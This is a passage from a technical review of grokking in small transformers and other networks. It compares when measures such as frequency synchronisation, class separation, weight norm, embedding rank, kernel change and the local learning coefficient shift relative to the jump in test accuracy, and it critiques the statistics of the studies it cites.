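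In transformers, the same test gave the opposite order. The new readout trailed the network in all 30 runs, reaching 50% accuracy a median of 500 to 1,200 updates later, depending on the set-up. The fitting procedure gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies of the label, while the transformer's features carried only 7 to 13 of them at that point. When the experimenters kept only the eight frequencies strongest on the training data, the new readout led in all ten of the main runs at p = 113, by a median of 700 updates. Without this filter, it had trailed in those runs by a median of 1,200. The network's own scores, filtered to the same eight frequencies, led the unfiltered network by about as much as the new readout did. So the filter mainly removes memorised terms, as the restricted loss does, but here without using information from the finished network.

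The five seeds in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* are weaker evidence than they look. The correlation between singular-value entropy and Fourier alignment before grokking was −0.76 even in the weakest seed, and the paper reports p-values below 10⁻²³. But those p-values are calculated from roughly 260 readings along each training run, and the usual calculation treats such readings as independent. Any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions during the plateau will have a strong negative correlation.

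### Multiplication needs a different order

The results so far concern addition, where the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are already in the right order around the circle. Multiplication at first seemed to work differently. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found that a transformer that had grokked modular multiplication used all frequencies about equally. With frequencies used this evenly, a measure based on a few strong ones would have nothing to detect.

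The structure is there, but in a different order. Take multiplication modulo 7, and list the powers of 3: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, after which the list repeats. A number's position in this list, counting from 0, is its discrete logarithm. The number 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3. Adding the positions gives 5, and the number at position 5 is 5, which is indeed 2 × 6 modulo 7. In this order, multiplication is just addition on a clock with six hours. (Zero never appears in the list, so these experiments leave it out.)

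A network can therefore multiply with the same circle rule if it places the numbers round the circle in the order of their logarithms. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, checked this in a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. In the usual order of the numbers, the embedding had a Gini coefficient of 0.07, and none of the 512 hidden units had more than 85% of its strength at one frequency. In discrete-log order, the Gini coefficient was 0.58, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the units exceeded 85%. Nguyen examined the network only after training, so these figures don't show when the structure formed. In follow-up runs at the same prime, about 80% of seeds showed the mechanism, so a measure built on it might miss some networks.

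Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tracked this kind of structure over time using a matrix that records which combinations of inputs the predictions are most sensitive to. If only the distance round the circle between two numbers matters, the matrix has constant diagonals. Such a matrix is called circulant, and Fourier waves are the patterns it rescales without otherwise changing. Circulant deviation measures how much the entries vary along each diagonal. In two-layer networks at p = 61, it fell for 5 to 10 epochs while the test loss was still high and flat. For multiplication and division, they had to put the matrix into discrete-log order before computing the measure.

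### Twenty seeds on nine tasks

Sivasankar tested whether the choice of order affects timing, with many more networks. The measure is called the frequency synchronisation degree. For multiplication, it works as follows:

1. For each possible answer, average every hidden unit's activation over the input pairs that give that answer. Reactions to particular inputs largely cancel, which leaves each unit's response to the answer itself.
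2. List the answers in a chosen order and split each unit's response into frequencies.
3. Find each unit's strongest frequency.
4. Find the frequency that is strongest for the most units, and the share of units that have it.
5. Rescale the share to (share − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance is one divided by the number of possible frequencies.

A score of 1 means every unit has the same frequency, and 0 means the units are spread evenly over all frequencies. At p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, so a score of 0.50 requires about 51% of the units to share a frequency. Under the stricter of two timing rules, a network has synchronised when its score reaches 0.50, exceeds the usual level for untrained networks, and stays there for 500 steps.

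Sivasankar trained two-layer transformers on nine tasks with 20 seeds each, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. Three tasks were multiplication modulo p, for p = 59, 97 and 113, with 30% of the table used for training. The other six were group tasks, in which a network learns how operations combine. One used permutations of five objects, one used rotations and reflections of a polygon, and four involved adding pairs of numbers, with each coordinate wrapping around separately. For these six tasks, the analogue of a frequency is an irreducible representation, one of the basic patterns into which functions on the group decompose. Of the 180 networks, 179 grokked.

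In discrete-log order, the stricter rule gave average leads of 1,960 steps at p = 59, 1,237 at p = 97 and 405 at p = 113. The average at p = 113 includes seven networks, out of 20, that synchronised only at or after the grokking step.

Those seven cases may reflect the measure more than the networks. The score rises as more units share a single frequency, but a circle rule usually needs several. A layer that divided its units equally among five frequencies would score only about 0.19 at p = 113, however well it worked. Nguyen's network at the same prime had four strong frequencies. A network could therefore have a working rule well before half of its units settle on one frequency. One way to check would be to count the units on the two or three most common frequencies together.

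### How much the order changes the timing

With the shared threshold of 0.50, discrete-log order gave the earlier signal in 59 of the 60 multiplication networks, but the wrong order could hardly have given the earlier signal at that threshold. Even if every unit in a layer followed the same single discrete-log frequency, the layer would score only about 0.35 to 0.40 in the wrong order, because reordering the answers breaks up the wave.

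A fairer comparison gives each order its own threshold, a fixed amount above the score that 95% of untrained networks stay below. The table shows how many networks reached the threshold earlier in the task's own basis than in the other order, and how many reached it later. It excludes ties, and all results are for signals that lasted 500 steps.

| Task | Own basis against the usual order, rise of 0.10 | Own basis against the usual order, rise of 0.20 | Own basis against random orders, rise of 0.20 |
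|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, p = 59 | 20–0 | 18–2 | 18–2 |
| Multiplication, p = 97 | 20–0 | 20–0 | 20–0 |
| Multiplication, p = 113 | 17–1 | 19–0 | 20–0 |
| Permutations of five objects | 12–8 | 19–1 | 19–1 |
| Rotations and reflections | 5–11 | 7–11 | 10–9 |
| Two clocks, 4 and 5 hours | 4–2 | 6–7 | 14–4 |
| Two clocks, 5 and 5 hours | 5–7 | 4–6 | 16–4 |
| Two clocks, 8 and 9 hours | 6–4 | 7–5 | 19–0 |
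| Two clocks, 8 and 8 hours | 3–6 | 5–6 | 20–0 |

For multiplication, the result holds even at the smallest rise, where the wrong order has plenty of room to reach its threshold. For permutations, it depends on how large a rise is required. On the two-clock tasks, the right basis clearly beats random orders but not the dataset's own order of elements, probably because that order already preserves most of the regular pattern. On rotations and reflections, the right basis shows no advantage.

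The right basis matters most when the usual order of the answers badly scrambles the pattern. A Fourier signal on a new task might therefore appear late only because the experimenter listed the answers in the wrong order.

### What the first version claimed

This happened in the first version of the study, *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*. Synchronisation on multiplication modulo 97 came 10,000 steps after grokking, and Sivasankar concluded that the early signal was specific to addition. But that analysis had averaged each unit's activation over pairs with the same sum instead of the same product. With the right averaging and order, and also a lower threshold, synchronisation at the same prime came an average of 1,237 steps before grokking.

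The first version was mainly about addition. In nine runs at five primes, synchronisation came 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking, with a mean of 1,722. Sivasankar called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the Fourier circuit, but has since withdrawn both claims. The evidence for the causal claim came from changing the weight decay after a network had synchronised. This can show that weight decay affects how much longer grokking takes, but not what synchronisation causes, because synchronisation was the same in every branch. The second claim fails because memorisation comes earlier.

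The current version does not rely on the addition results. A reader had noticed inconsistent numbers, and two tables in the first version do give different steps, 1,500 and 2,500, for when the same run synchronises. The leads may well be real, since Nanda and colleagues also found Fourier structure on the plateau, but the figure of 1,722 steps should no longer count as evidence.

The first version of the significance test was also broken. To see whether a score could arise by chance, it shuffled the strongest frequencies among the hidden units and recomputed the score. But the score depends only on how many units share the most common frequency, and shuffling doesn't change that number. For example, if the strongest frequencies of three units are 5, 5 and 9, two of the three units still share a frequency after any shuffle. Every shuffled score therefore equalled the real one, apart from rounding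 errors of about 10⁻¹⁶.

Later drafts had a subtler error. Each ordinary wave corresponds to two complex waves that turn in opposite directions, and the code treated these as different frequencies, so rounding errors decided which of the two counted as a unit's strongest. In a simulated layer where every unit followed the same wave, the score was 0.52 instead of 1.00, which would barely have passed a threshold of 0.50. The current version merges the two complex waves.

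### Why untrained networks make a better baseline

Sivasankar replaced the shuffle test with 200 untrained networks for each task and order. The aim is to detect structure that a network has learned, so the baseline should differ from the trained network only in not having been trained. Unlike random numbers, an untrained transformer's activations come from the same layers and activation function as the trained network's, and they are averaged over answers in the same way.

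For multiplication in discrete-log order, the 95th percentile was 0.02 to 0.03 with random numbers but 0.20 to 0.26 with untrained networks. Compared with the random numbers, many networks would have looked significantly synchronised before their first training step. The group tasks are noisier, and one untrained network on rotations and reflections scored 0.635.

The new baseline changed none of the synchronisation times, because the threshold of 0.50 was already above the 95th percentile for every task. The baseline is mainly useful for showing that the threshold is reasonable and for comparing different orders fairly.

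However, an untrained network cannot substitute for one that has memorised its training set and learned nothing general. A measure could rise well above the untrained level just because fitting the data changes the hidden units.

### Memorisation leads too

This gap matters because memorisation came before the test-accuracy jump in every run that grokked, and its average lead was longer than synchronisation's. The first version reported that synchronisation's nine positive leads out of nine were statistically significant (p ≈ 0.004). By that standard, reaching 99% training accuracy would count as a better precursor than synchronisation.

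A natural control is a network that memorises and never generalises. Nanda and colleagues show one such run, trained without weight decay. Its excluded loss did not rise, as expected if the measure tracks the rule rather than the end of memorisation. This is encouraging, but it is only one run. In Sivasankar's study, only one of 180 networks failed to grok, which is far too few to estimate how often the synchronisation measure gives a false positive.

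Mallinar and colleagues avoid the problem by training kernel machines as well as neural networks. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the training data exactly and reweighting the inputs according to what mattered in the last fit. Training accuracy is therefore 100% from the first iteration, so later changes can't be a side effect of ongoing memorisation. At p = 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight iterations, while circulant deviation improved almost linearly from the start. The result may not carry over to transformers, but it shows that structure can build up while test accuracy is flat, without any change in how well the model fits the training data.

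The comparison between orders also indicates that the early signal in discrete-logarithm order probably reflects the multiplication rule, because a network that is only memorising products has no obvious reason to organise its units that way.

Even if the measure detects the right thing, it only weakly predicts when grokking will happen. Across Sivasankar's runs, the pooled rank correlation between synchronisation time and grokking time was 0.18, so networks that synchronised earlier had a slight tendency to grok earlier. If grokking time were synchronisation time plus an independent wait, an ordinary correlation of 0.18 would mean that the standard deviation of the wait was about 5.5 times that of synchronisation time. The true relationship may be stronger, since the 0.50 threshold and the 500-step rule both add noise to the synchronisation times.

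The two other experiments with several seeds support the same conclusion. Memorisation ended at about the same epoch in all five of Nanda and colleagues' networks, and useful features appeared within the same 500 updates in all 20 networks of *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, but in both experiments the time of the jump varied between networks. If grokking were a single transition that started earlier in some seeds than in others, the seeds that started earlier should usually have jumped earlier too. The weak link between the two times fits better with a second process that has its own duration and follows the formation of the Fourier structure, such as the removal of the memorised table. On a parity task, where such measures change only slightly before the jump, that second process would have to be very short or run alongside the first.

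## Representations, rank and kernel change compared with weight norm

A memorised table needs large weights, so if test accuracy jumps only after weight decay removes the table, the weight norm should fall before the jump. The jump might instead depend on the model learning better features. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) took this view early on and observed that generalisation coincides with the emergence of structure in the embeddings. Finding out which change comes first requires tracking both the norm and a measure of the features in the same runs, as Golwala did.

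### Class separation and weight norm in the same runs

Golwala measures how well the last hidden layer separates the answers. The calculation takes up to 1,500 held-out examples and groups them by their correct answer. The average activation of each group is its centre. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) is then

mean squared distance between pairs of centres ÷ mean squared distance from each example to its own centre

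Features that carry no information about the answer still give a ratio above zero, because the centres of small random groups differ by chance. With 15 examples per answer, the ratio expected from chance alone is about 2/14, or 0.14. The ratio rises above this level when examples with the same answer move closer together or the groups move apart.

In the main experiment, one-layer transformers learn multiplication modulo 97 from 30% of the table. As before, the ratio counts as having moved when it exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and the weight norm (here the sum of the norms of all the weight matrices) when it drops below 75% of its value at that step. Golwala chose both thresholds using a separate seed before the main runs.

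Over eight seeds, the ratio changed an average of 950 steps before the grokking step (standard deviation 250), and the weight norm fell an average of 450 steps after it (standard deviation 200). In every run, the ratio changed first, then accuracy passed 95%, and then the norm fell.

Golwala reran five of these seeds to test early stopping. The average lead was similar (980 steps), but individual leads ranged from 200 to 2,000. The reruns did not reproduce the earlier runs, since seed 42 grokked at step 5,000 the first time and step 5,900 the second. The order of events therefore looks reliable on this task, but the lead varies more than the first eight runs suggest.

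The table adds Golwala's other tasks and settings, which have one run each. A minus sign marks a lag.

| Task | Grokking step | Lead of the ratio | Lead of the norm | Ratio's lead as a share of the steps after 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, p = 97 (mean of 8) | 5,100 | 950 | −450 | 45% |
| Multiplication, p = 97 | 3,900 | 400 | −700 | 44% |
| Addition, p = 97 | 4,400 | 400 | −700 | 29% |
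| Division, p = 97 | 9,100 | 2,900 | −700 | 48% |
| Multiplication, p = 43 | 6,500 | 1,800 | −1,000 | 51% |
| Multiplication, p = 67 | 8,500 | 2,600 | −600 | 47% |
| Multiplication, p = 113 | 4,500 | 800 | −600 | 53% |
| Multiplication, p = 97, 20% of table | 15,800 | 3,400 | −1,100 | 27% |
| Permutations of five objects | 20,200 | 14,800 | 12,600 | 86% |

Golwala interprets the long lead on division as a sign that features reorganise longer before the jump on harder tasks. Most of the difference between tasks comes from the late baseline, which limits a network that groks at step 3,900 to a lead of at most 800 steps. The last column corrects for this by dividing the lead by the time between the baseline and the jump, which gives 44% for multiplication and 48% for division.

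The norm's lag hardly depends on how long the network took to grok. It was 700 steps for both the multiplication run, which grokked at step 3,900, and the division run, which grokked at step 9,100. If weight decay had steadily shrunk the weights during the plateau, the slower run would have crossed the 75% line well before its jump. With the learning rate of 0.001 and decay strength of 1 used here, unopposed decay removes a quarter of the norm in about 290 steps, but the norm in the division run stayed above the line for 6,800 steps after the baseline. The gradient of the training loss must have been counteracting the decay until the network could fit the data with smaller weights. On these tasks, the large fall in the norm therefore looks like a result of generalisation. A smaller fall before the jump could still matter, and the 75% rule would miss it.

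### The permutation run

Under the same rule, the norm changed well before the jump on permutations of five objects. It fell below 75% of its baseline at step 7,600, and the network grokked 12,600 steps later. This was a single run with a deeper and wider transformer, but it shows that the norm does not always lag. It also suggests that the network still needed something else after both changes, since they were over long before accuracy reached 95%.

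The text of Golwala's paper doesn't match this result. It describes the norm and a gradient-based signal as changing around step 12,500, some 7,000 steps after the ratio. In the paper's table, they crossed their thresholds at steps 7,600 and 7,700, about 2,200 steps after the ratio. They led the test-accuracy jump by 12,600 and 12,500 steps, so the 12,500 in the text seems to be a lead misreported as a step number. The table supports the conclusion that the ratio moved first, but not the claim that the other measures lag.

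It is unclear why the ratio rose so early on this task. One possibility is that the network had learned only whether each product is an even or odd permutation, which depends only on whether its two factors are even or odd. This would separate the even answers from the odd ones and so raise the ratio, but it would still leave 60 candidates for each answer.

### How close the ratio is to test accuracy

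Golwala computes the ratio on held-out examples so that memorisation can't inflate it, but the calculation also uses the correct answers to those examples. Once the last hidden layer groups held-out examples by answer, a suitable readout can classify them, so the ratio is closely related to test accuracy.

In the early-stopping runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the ratio crossed its threshold was already between 32% and 37% in three of the five runs and 99% in a fourth, compared with about 1% for blind guessing. If grokking were defined as reaching 30% test accuracy instead of 95%, the ratio would lead it by at most 200 steps in those four runs. On multiplication, the ratio therefore mainly marks the start of the visible rise in accuracy.

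This may also explain why the ratio tracks the timing of the jump so well. Over the eight seeds, the step at which the ratio moved has a correlation of 0.85 with the grokking step (0.57 in the five repeats). Sivasankar's synchronisation measure managed only 0.18. The norm's correlation with the grokking step is higher still, at 0.94 and 0.98. On multiplication, class separation, accuracy and the large fall in the norm thus behave like parts of one event, while on permutations they come apart. (Golwala also used the ratio to trigger changes to the optimiser, which is a test of cause more than of timing.)

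### Does rank fall before, with or after the jump?

Some measures need no held-out labels. *Less is More* (2025) tracks one of them, the local intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations on the training set, which is the number of directions in which nearby activations vary. The estimate uses the ratio of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds 2 for a fraction 2^(−d) of points. That is half the points on a line, a quarter on a plane and about 0.1% in ten dimensions, so d can be estimated from the observed ratios.

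The experimenters trained two-layer transformers on 10% to 50% of the table for addition modulo 197, using five seeds for each amount. The dimension rose in every network during the first few thousand steps. In the networks that grokked, it began to fall when validation accuracy started to rise. The networks trained on 10% or 15% of the table did not grok within 60,000 steps, and their dimension stayed mostly flat after that early rise.

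The paper describes this drop in dimension as predicting grokking, but it also reports that the drop coincides with the start of the rise in test accuracy. The drop is still useful because it can be detected from the training data alone. The flat curves are harder to interpret, because the networks that failed to grok also had the least data, and a small training set might by itself keep the dimension flat. A better control would compare networks that grok with networks that don't, all trained on the same amount of data.

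Other studies of activations report different timing. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) found that changes in effective dimensionality consistently came before the jump. According to Truong's summary of work by Brown and colleagues, intrinsic dimension on modular division rose as generalisation began, then fell below its earlier level. On such a curve, a detector triggered only by a fall would fire later than one triggered by any change.

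Studies of weight matrices also disagree. According to Truong, Yunis and colleagues (2024) found that the drop in validation loss coincided with the appearance of low-rank solutions in all the weight matrices. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also tracked singular values through training and found neither grokking nor low-rank weights without enough weight decay. Because removing weight decay removes both, this result can't show whether either depends on the other.

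Truong disputes that the fall in rank coincides with grokking. In two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 59, the effective rank of the embedding was about 50 at the grokking step in the fastest runs and fell to about 7 with much longer training. The fall ended a median of 18,000 steps after grokking, but Yunis and colleagues might have been describing the main part of the fall rather than its end.

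Comparing the share of the fall completed by the grokking step is fairer. That share was 66% for Truong's two-layer network and 87% for the plain transformer. Truong then added only layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales each token's activations to a standard mean and spread, and the transformer's share dropped to 25%. Whether most of the fall comes before or after the jump can therefore depend on one common architectural component, though this experiment used few seeds.

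Truong tested one explanation for the effect: LayerNorm makes later layers insensitive to the overall size of their inputs, so the network might reach the right answers before it needs to compress its embedding. If so, a simpler normalisation that only removes the size of each token's embedding should have the same effect. But with this normalisation, 90% of the fall came before the jump, much as in the plain transformer. Truong rejected the explanation, using success criteria set in advance.

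These shares also don't show how much of the fall happened during the plateau. They are measured from the start of training, so the 87% includes any drop in rank during memorisation.

The signal comes later in tasks without modular arithmetic. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* trained transformers on matching brackets and translating commands into actions, and tracked the gap between the two largest singular values of a matrix in the attention layer. A large gap means one direction dominates. In the bracket task, the gap grew from 0.03 to as much as 1.89, but was still small at the grokking step and kept growing long afterwards.

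| Study | What changes | Timing relative to the jump |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Tame Grokking* | effective dimensionality of representations | before |
| *Less is More* | local intrinsic dimension of training activations | falls as accuracy starts to rise |
| Yunis and colleagues | rank of the weight matrices | with the drop in validation loss |
| Truong, plain transformer | effective rank of the embedding | 87% of the fall by the grokking step |
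| Truong, two-layer network | effective rank of the embedding | 66% by the grokking step |
| Truong, transformer with LayerNorm | effective rank of the embedding | 25% by the grokking step |
| *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* | gap between the two largest singular values | mostly after |

### Rank can fall without the norm

Weight decay reduces both rank and norm. Truong separated the two by holding the total weight norm constant throughout training in the two-layer networks whose rank fell from about 50 to 7. The networks still grokked and their embeddings still compressed, so neither change required the norm to be falling at the time.

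In another set of runs, with ordinary weight decay of strength 0.5, the embedding's rank was about 22 when the network grokked and stayed near that level for a while. The rank later fell to about 4 while the norm roughly doubled.

Low rank doesn't seem necessary for good test accuracy either. At the smallest norm Truong tried, the networks levelled off at about 99% test accuracy, and the embedding still had a rank of 42 after 200,000 steps. Truong treats this as a boundary case because accuracy never reached 100%, but it would count as grokking under most thresholds in use.

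A fall in embedding rank is therefore unlikely to trigger the jump, at least in these networks. Even where rank falls first, the order alone would not show that the fall causes the jump. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) says that its own results do not establish that the collapse in rank causes generalisation.

### The lazy-to-rich account

Rank and class separation describe a network's features at one moment, while changes in the neural tangent kernel show whether the network is learning new features. One of the best-known explanations of grokking uses this kernel. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a network first fits its training data with its initial features and learns better ones only later.

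The early stage is lazy training. While the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output for an input x is roughly

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In lazy training, the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed list of features for x, and training changes only the coefficient on each feature. The kernel is the inner product of two inputs' feature lists, so it stays fixed too. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the gradients, so the features and the kernel also change.

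Kumar and colleagues study a case in which they can follow both stages. The inputs have D dimensions, and the target is the square of a single hidden direction, y = ½(β · x)². A method with a fixed kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that is about 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constants. With a training set between those sizes, the network can fit its data early using unsuitable features and still generalise later. In their experiment, the test loss first rose while the network was fitting the data with linear functions of the input. It fell once the weights began to turn towards β, after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs.

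The weight norm rose while this network grokked. Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and also saw the norm rise in a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23. Like Golechha's experiments, these runs show that grokking does not require a falling norm.

Their account also explains why earlier studies linked grokking to large initial weights, which make a network lazier. Multiplying the network's output by a large factor α has a similar effect without changing the weights. The network can then fit the data by moving its weights only slightly, and the gradients hardly change. Kumar and colleagues varied α in the addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Larger values lengthened the delay, and lowering α to 0.15 almost eliminated it.

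### Why a fixed kernel struggles with addition

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) explain why the initial features are so bad at modular addition. An untrained network has no information about the order of the numbers, so a method with a fixed kernel would do just as well, on average, if the numbers were randomly relabelled. To do well on addition, it would therefore have to do well on every relabelled version too, and no single kernel can do that without training on much of the table.

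They prove that, when trained on less than some constant fraction of the table, such a method has an expected squared error at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. A two-layer network that has left the lazy regime generalises from about p^(5/3) of the p² sums, ignoring logarithmic factors, if it fits its training sums with a wide enough margin relative to its largest weight. The relevant norm here is the size of the largest weight, whereas most timing studies plot a total over all weights.

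The theorem makes early failure plausible. However, grokking experiments usually train on at least 30% of the table, which is itself a constant fraction, and the theorem does not establish whether 30% is below its limit. The theorem also concerns squared error, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a fixed kernel must get most answers wrong.

In two-layer networks trained on addition, the kernel hardly changed until the networks had fitted the training data, and then it changed drastically. The lazy-to-rich account predicts this order.

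### Kernel change during the plateau

However, *Two Speeds of Learning* cites a study by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that found the kernel changed meaningfully before grokking began.

The two findings may be compatible, because they measure kernel change with different distances. Mohamadi and colleagues plot the plain distance between the current kernel and the initial one, which also grows when the weights merely get larger. In their two-layer network, the output scales with the third power of the overall weight size and the kernel with the fourth. If every weight grew by 50%, the kernel would become about five times as large and its distance from the initial kernel would be about four times the initial kernel's size, but the pattern of similarities between inputs would stay the same.

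Zheng and colleagues use the distance that ignores scale, which would be zero in this example. With cross-entropy loss and little regularisation, weights tend to keep growing after a network has fitted its data. That growth could make an early change in the kernel's pattern look negligible on a plot of the distance that includes scale, even when the change is clear on a plot of the other. Computing both distances in the same runs would settle the question.

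*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect the kernel to change during the plateau. It studies networks trained on squared loss with weight decay, which leaves a small training error, as in Tian's theory. In this account, the error keeps pushing the kernel towards a structure that suits the task, so the kernel should start to improve well before the jump.

### Features and readout at different speeds

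In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues split a network into an encoder, which is everything up to the last hidden layer, and a readout, which is the final linear layer. They argue that both learn from the beginning, but that the readout adapts to the training set faster than the encoder finds features that generalise.

The critical dimension tracks the encoder by measuring how easily the answers can be separated. Suppose someone projects the last hidden layer onto a set of random directions and looks for a flat boundary between the examples of two answers. The critical dimension is roughly the number of directions at which such a boundary exists half of the time. A few directions are enough when the answers form tight, distant groups, but it takes many more when the groups overlap in most directions.

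Under a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, the critical dimension should stay near its initial value during the plateau and fall sharply at the jump. Chou and colleagues tested this on modular addition, permutations of five objects and a parity task, training a transformer and a simpler network on each task with three seeds per combination. They date the onset of grokking very early, at 5% of the final test accuracy (or 60% accuracy on the parity task, where guessing gets half right). Between roughly 20% and 80% of the total fall in critical dimension came before onset when measured on training examples, and between 5% and 50% when measured on test examples.

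This evidence contradicts the strict reading. How much more one can conclude depends on which figures one uses. A network has to separate its training examples to memorise them, so one would expect an early fall on the training set anyway. The test figures are more informative, and at 5% most of the improvement still comes after onset. Both ranges also include the period before the network had finished memorising, so they overstate the change during the plateau.

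The shares also don't show that the features improved at a steady rate. For example, if 20% of the fall took place over 5,000 steps and the other 80% over the next 1,000, the later change would be 20 times as fast. Chou and colleagues' curves are gradual, but a large early share alone would not prove that the change was gradual.

For the readout, Chou and colleagues use a different measure, the alignment between the last layer's kernel and the labels, which is high when examples with the same answer have similar activations. Under idealised conditions, it is proportional to how quickly a new readout would start to reduce the loss. During the plateau, the alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples, and this difference shrank as the network grokked. The difference was much smaller throughout in comparable networks that did not grok. They conclude that the readout is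 learning in a direction that favours the training data.

But this measure depends only on the activations and the labels, not on the readout's weights, so the difference shows that the encoder itself organises training examples better than unseen ones. Some of the memorisation must therefore be in the features. The new readouts fitted in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* test more directly whether the old readout is limiting the network's performance, and their results in transformers were mixed.

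The split is more convincing for a known example of grokking on handwritten digits, in which the network starts with weights six times their usual size and trains on only 1,000 images. Chou and colleagues found that the critical dimension rose before test accuracy improved, and that a new readout also became less accurate, so the features were getting worse. The network ended at about 80% test accuracy, on a task where a standard support vector machine gets close to 98%. With normal initial weights and more data, the delay disappeared. A late rise in test accuracy can therefore have a cause other than the slow formation of a general rule, and timing results from this set-up may not apply to arithmetic.

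### A weaker version of the account

Features can start to change early under the lazy-to-rich account. Kumar and colleagues treat lazy training as an approximation, and the kernel of a finite network always moves a little. Their explanation only requires the early changes to be too small or too slow to help with unseen data, so that the network fits its training set mostly with its initial features. A slow fall in critical dimension during the plateau is compatible with this explanation.

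The controls in *Two Speeds of Learning* support this version. *Two Speeds of Learning* obtained an addition transformer that did not grok by reducing the scale of its final layer from 2 to 0.3, with the learning rate adjusted to match and the amount of training data unchanged. Kumar and colleagues make a network less lazy by reducing its output scale. So output scale controls the delay here, as their account predicts, although the network was never strictly lazy.

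But the weaker version is harder to test. It no longer implies that the kernel should stay still until the jump, so early kernel change can't refute it. It is also hard to distinguish from the idea of two parts learning at different speeds. Its main remaining prediction is that a network should grok sooner if useful features form sooner. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports such an effect, with networks generalising up to 2.75 times faster when training pushed their representations towards the task's structure.

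A more specific test would compare the network with a linearised copy, which has the same starting weights but keeps its initial features. While the two make nearly the same predictions on unseen inputs, changes in the network's features have not yet affected generalisation, however large they look on a kernel or rank measure. If the predictions diverge long before test accuracy rises, even the weaker version of the claim is doubtful.

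## The learning coefficient and curvature over training

The local learning coefficient (LLC) and the Hessian trace describe how much the training loss rises when the network's current weights change slightly, whereas class separation, rank and the kernel describe what the network computes. The LLC and Hessian trace should both change as a compact rule replaces the memorised table, and measuring them requires only the training data.

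### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose a network's weights are at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number. The exponent λ is the LLC. It has nothing to do with weight decay, which happens to share its symbol. From here on, λ means weight decay again and "LLC" stands for the exponent.

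A model with only two weights, x and y, shows what the exponent measures.

| Loss | Shape of the low-loss region | Area | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | disc | πε | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | stretched oval | proportional to ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| x², with y between −1 and 1 | strip | 4√ε | 1/2 |

Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip only by a factor of 10. The first loss has a regular minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction and the LLC is half the number of weights. The other two minima are degenerate, with at least one direction in which the loss rises more slowly or not at all, so their LLC is lower. The logarithm in the formula matters only in special cases such as the loss x²y², which has a cross-shaped low-loss region, an m of 2 and an LLC of again 1/2.

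The trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, adds up the curvature in all directions. The trace is 4 for the loss x² + y² and 200 for 100x², although 100x² has the lower LLC. Making a valley steeper raises the trace but leaves the LLC unchanged, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

### The free energy has no clock

Bayesian statistics gives each weight setting a probability that falls as its loss rises. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the total probability in it, before normalisation, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. With n training examples and an average loss of L at the region's minimum, the free energy is roughly

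nL + LLC · log n

The second term comes from the volume of settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, since only these keep much of their probability. That volume is roughly (1/n)^LLC, so its negative logarithm is roughly LLC · log n.

For example, 40% of the addition table modulo 53 is about 1,124 sums, so log n is 7.02. If a memorising and a generalising solution fit these sums equally well but have LLCs of 500 and 400, the memorising solution's free energy is 702 higher. To offset this, its average loss would have to be 0.62 lower than the generalising solution's, which is impossible when both losses are close to zero.

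The free energy can therefore be used to rank two solutions but, like the equilibrium theory of Rubin and colleagues, it can't be used to predict when training will move from one to the other. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) likewise use the LLC to compare solutions and treat the timing as a matter of the optimiser's dynamics.

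This ranking is only loosely linked to actual training. Gradient descent on small random batches is noisy, and under some conditions the noise makes it behave like a sampler that spends most of its time in regions of low free energy. But it may take far longer than any real run to start behaving this way. Nanda and colleagues also used the whole training set at every step, so their networks grokked without any batch noise.

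Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for the LLC of two-layer networks with squared activations, but these don't show that the LLC falls during grokking, so the evidence for a fall has to come from measurements. With modulus p and K hidden units, a memorising solution has an LLC of at most pK/2, and a typical solution with learned features has an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the bound for memorising is 27,136 and the value for learned features is 80,896. This doesn't establish that the generalising solution is more complex, because the first formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the readout, while the second counts nearly every weight. The second also assumes that no hidden units are redundant. Cullen and colleagues point out that a trained network may use fewer distinct units, which would lower its LLC.

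### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

The usual estimate comes from sampling the weights around a saved checkpoint:

1. Record the training loss at the checkpoint.
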